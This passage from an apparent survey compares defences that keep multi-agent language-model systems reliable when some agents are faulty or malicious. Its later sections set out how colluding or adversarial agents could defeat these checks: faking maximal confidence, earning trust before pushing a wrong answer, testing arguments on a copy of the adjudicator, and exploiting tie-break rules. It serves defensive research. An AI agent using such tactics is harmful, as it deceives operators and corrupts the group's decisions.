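Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language-model agents remain reliable even when six are malicious, far beyond the one-third limit. Their method, CP-WBFT, attaches a confidence to each reply. Every agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then returns the answer with the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

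The "malicious" agents were weaker models with the same helpful prompts as the honest agent, so they were faulty rather than adversarial. In the runs that used stated confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. Each task had ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong.

Even so, in the fully connected group on mathematics, 70 per cent of the initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have been right at least 65 per cent of the time. The group ended with the right answer to nine of the ten questions. On ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, groups got only two to four right, depending on the network.

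A second version estimates confidence from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while writing a reply. Zheng and colleagues train a small classifier on these numbers to predict whether the reply is right. With Llama 3.1 as the honest agent and six copies of the older Llama 3, this version chose the right answer every time in all seven arrangements.

In these runs, exactly one of the seven agents started with the right answer to each question. That honest agent alone would have scored 100 per cent, so the method succeeded by recognising its answer among six wrong ones. Signs that record only whether agents agree could not have done this. If the six share a wrong answer, the simple signed readout gives each of them a total of 4 and the honest agent −6. If they all give different wrong answers, all seven agents tie at −6. The classifier succeeds because it has labelled examples of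 right and wrong replies from outside the exchange.

Results also depend on whether success is measured by the group's answer or by each agent's. In a star network with a weak agent at the centre, the group's answer was right on every question, but only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer. The final rule had picked the most confident reply, which most agents never adopted. That is enough for an operator who needs one answer, but not if each agent then acts on its own conclusion.

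An agent can easily fake its stated confidence. Lee and colleagues gave one adversary a permanent confidence of 1.0, and on AIME 2025 the accuracy of the strong agents in a fully connected group under CP-WBFT fell from 78 per cent to zero. The attack does not test the version of CP-WBFT that reads hidden states, since an agent cannot change those by stating a higher confidence. But that version works only if the operator can read the hidden states of every agent's model, which rules out agents that run on somebody else's servers. Its classifiers also learned from ordinary mistakes, and an agent that lies on purpose may have different hidden states.

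### Combining probabilities

Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026), in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, remove the conversation between models. Each model answers a multiple-choice question once and gives its probability for every option. If the models disagree, a program passes numerical messages between these sets of probabilities. This procedure is called belief propagation and comes from decoding damaged radio signals.

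The problem it addresses is that weak agents can outvote a strong one without any hostility. If one model is right with probability $p$, above one half, and two others are right with probability $w$, independently, a vote among the three does worse than the first model alone when

$$w < \frac{p-\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{2p-1}$$

For $p = 0.8$, the threshold is two-thirds.

To protect the stronger model, the program limits how far the messages can move it. Let $a_i$ be the share of past questions on the same subject that model $i$ answered correctly, and $q_i$ the probability it gives its favourite option. Its openness to messages is

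$$\alpha_i = 1-\frac{(E_i q_i)^\gamma}{\sum_j (E_j q_j)^\gamma}, \qquad E_i = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the program separates strong models from weak ones. The messages $m_{f\to i}$, from checks on features such as subject expertise and past reliability, then change the model's probabilities $b_i$ by

$$\log b_i^{(t+1)} = \log b_i^{(0)} + \alpha_i \sum_f \log m_{f\to i}^{(t)}$$

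followed by rescaling. Each update starts again from the model's original probabilities, so repeated messages do not build on themselves.

Suppose three models have past accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and assign their top options probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, their openness is 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so the messages shift the most accurate model's probabilities half as far as the others'. The final answer combines the models' revised probabilities, again weighted by past accuracy.

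Mehrabi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, their method answered 79.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 73.5 for a majority vote and 79.2 for the best version of Graph-of-Agents. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 for Graph-of-Agents and 33.8 for the best single model. About seven of the ten points gained over the single model came from choosing, for each question, the model with the best record, and the other three came from messages and weighting.

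The method reduces computation more than it improves accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, it used three model calls and about 360 tokens per question, while Graph-of-Agents used 11 calls and 19,000 tokens.

None of the main experiments included a hostile agent. Because the models don't converse, an attacker cannot persuade the others, but it can report any probabilities it likes. An attacker that has built up a good record and then reports a probability near 1 for a wrong option becomes both the hardest model to move and one of the most heavily weighted. Mehrabi and colleagues also test only multiple-choice questions, where every model chooses from the same options.

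### Verifiers

A verifier scores the reasoning itself. Huang, Miin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Coopetition*, use a model trained to judge whether each step of a mathematical solution makes progress. After every step, an agent either collaborates, by merging its work with that of the highest-scoring peer, or competes, by asking high-scoring peers to criticise it. It picks the action $a$ with the larger value of

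$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average change in the verifier's score after that action, $N(a)$ is how often the agent has taken it, $N$ is the total number of actions and $C$ is 1.22. The second term favours the action that the agent has tried less. If collaborating six times gained 0.10 on average and competing four times gained 0.05, the values are 0.86 and 0.98, so the agent competes next.

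With DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o as the agents, the method solved 54 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. Self-correcting single models and plain debates solved 37 to 44 per cent. In a run of 2,000 problems, agents that collaborated changed 1,016 wrong answers to right ones and only 102 right answers to wrong ones, a far better ratio than in the debates described earlier. The formula for choosing actions contributed little. It scored 55.7 per cent, while a simple rule, to collaborate whenever the verifier's score was above 0.5 and otherwise compete, scored 54.1 per cent in the same test.

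The method still ends with a majority vote, so weaker agents can outvote a stronger one. When Huang, Miin and colleagues replaced Gemma 3 with QwQ-32B, which solved 74.75 per cent of the problems alone, the group solved only 52.25 per cent. They tested no adversarial agents and left tests of a degraded or manipulated verifier to future work. A verifier can rank one sound solution above four bad ones, but an attacker that learns what the verifier rewards could tailor its answers to score highly.

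The later version of SIGMA also tries to judge evidence without counting supporters, so its adjudicator does not receive the size of each camp as a measure of correctness. But He and colleagues use no outside tools to run code or check calculations, so a language model makes every judgement. When three replies disagree, the default settings require 10 calls, not counting the selection of agents: three initial answers, three comparisons, one recheck, two cross-examination messages and one adjudication. If two of the replies share a camp, an eleventh call extracts evidence.

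The table compares these defences. The third column gives the condition under which each method should work. For several methods, this condition is not a fixed share of honest agents.

| Method | Information used | Honest agents needed | Cost | Bad agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming (Anand and Pappas) | The order of the numbers and a bound on bad agents | More than two-thirds, for the guarantee | Sorting, beyond the agents' own calls | Attackers that push towards extremes, unaware of the filter |
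| SAC (Lee and colleagues) | Each receiver's own score for each reply | At most $F$ faulty or hostile neighbours per agent | $n(1+2T)$ calls | Weak agents, and adversaries that replay weak answers with false confidence |
| Credibility (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Past contributions and judged results | No fixed share; tested down to one in five | Two judge calls per round | Agents with prompts to insert subtle errors |
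| CP-WBFT (Zheng and colleagues) | Stated confidence or hidden states | One that is right and more confident than the rest | Little for stated confidence; training and internal access for hidden states | Weaker models that answer sincerely |
| Belief propagation (Mehrabi and colleagues) | Answer probabilities and past accuracy by subject | No fixed share; the best records must belong to honest models | One call per model | None in the main tests |
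| Adaptive Coopetition (Huang, Miin and colleagues) | A verifier's scores for reasoning steps | Enough right answers to win the final vote | Verifier scores and peer feedback in every round | None |
| SIGMA, later version (He and colleagues) | Support and contradiction, then a model's reading of the evidence | No fixed share; at least one right reply that the adjudicator recognises | 10 or 11 calls for three replies that disagree | Ordinary disagreement |
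| BPD | Agreement between messages, traced back from the final answer | A winning side that is right, with losing attackers at most $(n+3)/4$ | 5 to 8 per cent more time, without a rerun | Five kinds of prompted attack, and attackers told how the scoring works |

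## When agreement misleads any defence

Each defence compared above depends on a condition that agreement between agents cannot confirm, such as a limit on the number of bad agents or a judge that recognises the right reply. A short argument shows that any defence needs such a condition.

### The swap argument

Suppose a question has two possible answers, R and W, and some agents back each. Let $x_i$ be +1 if agent $i$ is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the relation assessor makes no mistakes, the sign of the edge between agents $i$ and $j$ is

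$$s_{ij} = x_i x_j = (-x_i)(-x_j)$$

Reversing every $x$ makes the right agents wrong and the wrong agents right, but it changes no sign. The same signed graph therefore fits both a world in which R is true and a world in which W is true. A deterministic rule that uses only the graph gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Choosing at random does not help, because a rule that returns R with probability $r$ is right with probability $r$ in the first world and at most $1-r$ in the second, an average of at most one half.

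The argument also holds when the camps differ in size. If three agents back R and two back W, either camp may be colluding while the other is honest.

The shop question shows the same limit if the shop instead cuts the price by 20 per cent and then raises the reduced price by 25 per cent. The right answer is now B, the same price, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If three agents still answer C and two answer B, the signed graph is the same as for the original question. A rule that uses only the graph and correctly returns C for the original question will also return C for this one, which is wrong.

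A reader that does the multiplication can tell the two questions apart. But reading the replies is not enough if both groups give equally convincing reasons that the reader cannot check. In one run from *MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for multi-agent debate, five GPT-4o agents had to name the top film in a table of worldwide box-office takings as of 2024. Two honest agents correctly answered *Avatar*, and three colluding agents answered *Avengers: Endgame*. The honest agents searched their documents again during the debate and ended up uncertain.

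*Avengers: Endgame* held first place between 2019 and 2021, so if the table were from 2020, the same answers could have come from three honest agents and two colluders. The only way to tell which agents are honest is to check the table.

### What breaks the tie

A defence needs information that differs between the two worlds. The table lists five kinds, using the group of five agents and the original shop question.

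| Outside information | How it separates right from wrong | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A known honest majority | If at most two agents are bad, a camp of three contains an honest one | Honest agents make the same mistake |
| A trusted agent | Its camp is right | It makes a mistake, or an attacker gains control of it |
| Past performance | Agents with better records count for more | An agent changes its behaviour, or its record comes from easier questions |
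| A test that can be run | A price of 100 falls to 80 and rises to 96, which rules out B | Both answers pass, or an attacker wrote the test |
| An adjudicator able to solve the problem | It works out the answer itself | It makes the same mistake as the wrong camp |

When there are only two possible answers, a trusted agent's $x$ and the signs determine every other $x$. But the system's answer is then the trusted agent's answer, so the graph adds nothing if that agent can answer every question. The graph is more useful when the trusted party is a person with time to check only one reply, because the signs then show which other replies are right or wrong along with it.

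Past performance can justify following a minority. Suppose two agents that have been right 90 per cent of the time back R, and three that have been right 60 per cent of the time back W. If their errors are independent, their records still hold and neither answer was more likely at the start, the odds in favour of R are

$$\frac{(0.9/0.1)^2}{(0.6/0.4)^3} = \frac{81}{3.375} = 24$$

R is therefore right with a probability of 96 per cent, although it has fewer supporters.

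The experiments on credibility scores offer some evidence that such information helps. One baseline that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested returns the reply with the highest total similarity to all the others, much like a signed readout without negative edges. When three of the five agents were adversarial, weighting replies by credibility generally did better than this baseline. The adversaries were not instructed to agree on one wrong answer, so the test was milder than one with collusion.

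### How often different models make the same mistake

A known honest majority is useful only if honest agents do not all make the same mistake. Developers sometimes try to prevent this by using different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

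| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3 | 12.7 |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

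On HuggingFace, sharing a base architecture raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by 6.6. On Helm, the company mattered less than accuracy. When a model was one standard deviation more accurate than average, its agreement with other models on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher. Strong models from several companies may therefore make less varied errors than one would expect. Part of this effect may come from the questions, because those that strong models still miss are more likely to be ambiguous or to have a mistake in the answer key.

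Random choice is also a low bar, since some wrong options tempt almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and then calculated

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

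The observed rate is the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of those where at least one is wrong. If that rate is 30 per cent and the expected rate is 20 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.125. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the models share errors as often as chance predicts.

Tieman and Markou then tested which differences between models go with fewer shared errors. They measured how much space a compression program saves by storing two models' texts together, which reveals shared patterns in how the models write. After they corrected for character frequency, the average $\kappa$ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When they sorted the pairs by difference in meaning instead, the average barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139.

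Tieman and Markou measured meaning with a version of MiniLM, the encoder that SIGMA's first version used for its signs. SIGMA also favours agents with dissimilar embeddings, which is partly meant to reduce correlated errors. Tieman and Markou's result gives reason to doubt that it does, although they compared models over 100 open-ended prompts, while SIGMA compares candidates' replies to a single question.

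*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors limit a vote. Fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 305 four-option questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. This figure may be too high, because it may count questions that only one model missed as full agreement. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, since they depended on a document the models did not have.

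A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The models' average accuracy was 74.6 per cent, and a majority vote among 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have been right on about 98 per cent. At least one model was right on 300 of the questions, but the vote was right on only 257 of these and wrong on the other 43.

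### False majorities without an attacker

Copies of one model share their weights and usually most of their prompt. They differ mainly in the random choices made while generating text. Suppose the model answers a question with W with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4. A majority will choose W 68 per cent of the time with five copies and 85 per cent of the time with 25. Adding copies makes the model's more probable answer win more often, whether or not it is right.

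*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reputation system for debates, deals with this by grouping agents that run on the same model and capping each group's total influence. The cap requires a reliable record of which model each agent uses. It would not have helped with text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, which made nearly identical errors under different names.

Signs can make a false majority more damaging. Suppose three copies of one model back a wrong answer, W, and support one another, while two other agents back the right answer, R. As in the earlier three-to-two example, only the smaller camp gets negative weights, so a system that removes agents with negative weights loses both supporters of R. The remaining graph looks more reliable than before because it has three positive edges and no contradiction, but every agent left in it backs W.

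A plain vote would also have returned W, but removing the arguments for R does further harm if another step follows the vote. Suppose an adjudicator that reads both sides would recognise R as correct in 40 per cent of such cases. Without any argument for R, the adjudicator can find the right answer only by solving the problem itself. BPD makes the same error when it flags the losing side after a false majority has won. In the tests on Colombian law, a filter that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded a correct one on as many as 43 questions, or 14 per cent.

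He et al. acknowledge that suppressing conflict could silence minority views, but they see this as a risk mainly in open-ended discussions. The later version of SIGMA keeps a representative reply from each camp, and they report that it recovered some right answers that had started in the minority. But the round of cross-examination in that version also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

When the minority's reply is kept, the adjudicator must still decide, and it may share the majority's mistake. Kim and colleagues tested a simple judge that marked other models using one model's answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own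 company. An adjudicator that reads the arguments may do better, but choosing one from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

### Attackers that know the rule

He and colleagues tested SIGMA's first version with malicious agents in the group, but these were easier opponents than colluders. There were four types:

- an agent that returns random text;
- a careless and overconfident reasoner;
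- a devil's advocate that opposes the majority whether or not it is right;
- a copycat that adopts the majority's answer.

None of these attackers agrees with another on a wrong answer, and none adapts to the defence. The devil's advocate contradicts most of the group by design, so a rule that penalises contradiction has an advantage against it. No published experiment appears to have tested a signed method against colluding agents. The advantage of colluding agents follows from the readout, which favours the larger camp, or a smaller one whose members support each other more strongly.

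Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested collusion, but only against voting and reputation methods. In one attack, all the malicious agents submitted the same wrong answer. In another, they gave different arguments for the same wrong conclusion, which would get past a check for near-identical replies. *MiniRep* combines each agent's record with an assessment of its current reply, based partly on agreement and partly on a small verifier model. On a set of mathematics problems, it averaged 61.95 per cent across all the attacks, compared with 54.37 for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 combinations of attack and group, but the attacks still lowered its score by nearly five points.

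An attacker can earn trust by supporting honest agents on early questions, then use that trust to promote a wrong answer later. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the example of ten agents finding the centre of the circle $x^2-6x+y^2+2y=9$. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three attackers with good records give (3, 1). If each attacker has a weight of 0.9 and each honest agent 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1.

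SIGMA draws a new graph for every question, so an attacker's good record does not improve its edges. But SIGMA's first version can use past performance to select agents, which could help an attacker join the group. BPD averages over the rounds of one conversation, so an attacker can hide by giving the right answer first. Both weaknesses follow from the formulas, and neither has a published test.

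**Imitating honest wording.** BPD appears to be the only signed method tested against an attacker that imitates honest wording. It largely withstood that attack, which is the modification attack described earlier. Nobody appears to have tried it on SIGMA, whose first version is probably more vulnerable because it took its signs from embeddings.

Xu and colleagues compare the problem to a known attack on distributed machine learning, in which a few colluding participants evade a distance filter by staying within the normal variation among honest participants. Their own attacks on climate claims typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the centre of the honest replies. The most unusual honest replies lay farther out, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacks would have removed those honest replies first.

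**Targeting the assessor, the adjudicator or the rule itself.** Wu and colleagues let an attacker reverse BPD's signs directly, but they did not test messages written to make the scoring model misjudge a relation. Attacks on SIGMA's assessor and adjudicator also remain untested. Ko and colleagues did not study signed methods, but their results suggest that adversarial arguments can mislead an adjudicator. An attacker that knows which model will adjudicate could try several arguments on its own copy of that model and send the most persuasive one.

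Attackers can exploit a detail as small as how a protocol breaks ties. Xu and colleagues found this weakness in their own protocol, which certifies that a group has agreed. In their example, eight honest agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Five say that it is insufficient and three say that it supports the claim. Two attackers vote with the three, creating a tie that the protocol's published rule breaks in favour of "support". The protocol then certifies the honest minority's verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the problem and reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points.

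### When agreement is good evidence

The swap argument rules out a guarantee, but a rule can still be right most of the time if one of the two worlds is much more common than the other. Many real failures are independent. One agent misreads a number, another forgets a condition and a third produces badly formatted text. Agents that fail independently rarely arrive at the same wrong answer, so agreement between two agents is good evidence that they are right.

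The strength of that evidence depends on how often wrong answers match. Suppose two agents are each right with probability $p$, independently of each other, and give the same wrong answer in a share $m$ of the cases in which both are wrong. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2\,m}$$

The table uses agents that are right 60 per cent of the time.

| Errors | Matching rate $m$ (%) | Right when the two agree (%) |
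|---|---|---|
| Scattered numerical slips (assumed) | 5 | 97.8 |
| Random choice among three wrong options | 33 | 87.1 |
| Average pair on Helm | 60 | 78.9 |
| Failing models on Colombian law | 87 | 72.1 |

Agreement raises the probability above 60 per cent in every row. However, the formula overestimates this probability because it treats failures as independent, when models tend to fail on the same questions. Unanimity is also weaker evidence when errors overlap. When five independent agents with 70 per cent accuracy all choose the same one of two options, they are right 98.6 per cent of the time. That falls to 81.6 per cent if they act as a single voter on a fifth of the questions.

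The measurements support part of this reply. On the Colombian questions, the majority vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15 models. Some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions, so the whole group rarely failed together. The values of $\kappa$ that Tieman and Markou found are well below 1. An operator who does not know which model is best therefore has good reason to prefer the vote to a model chosen at random. Signed methods can use the same information when the bad agents are only unreliable.

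The reply does not apply to colluding agents, because they choose how often their errors match. An operator can estimate how often ordinary errors match by testing agents on old questions with known answers, but colluders can answer those questions normally and then all give the same wrong answer on the one that matters to them.
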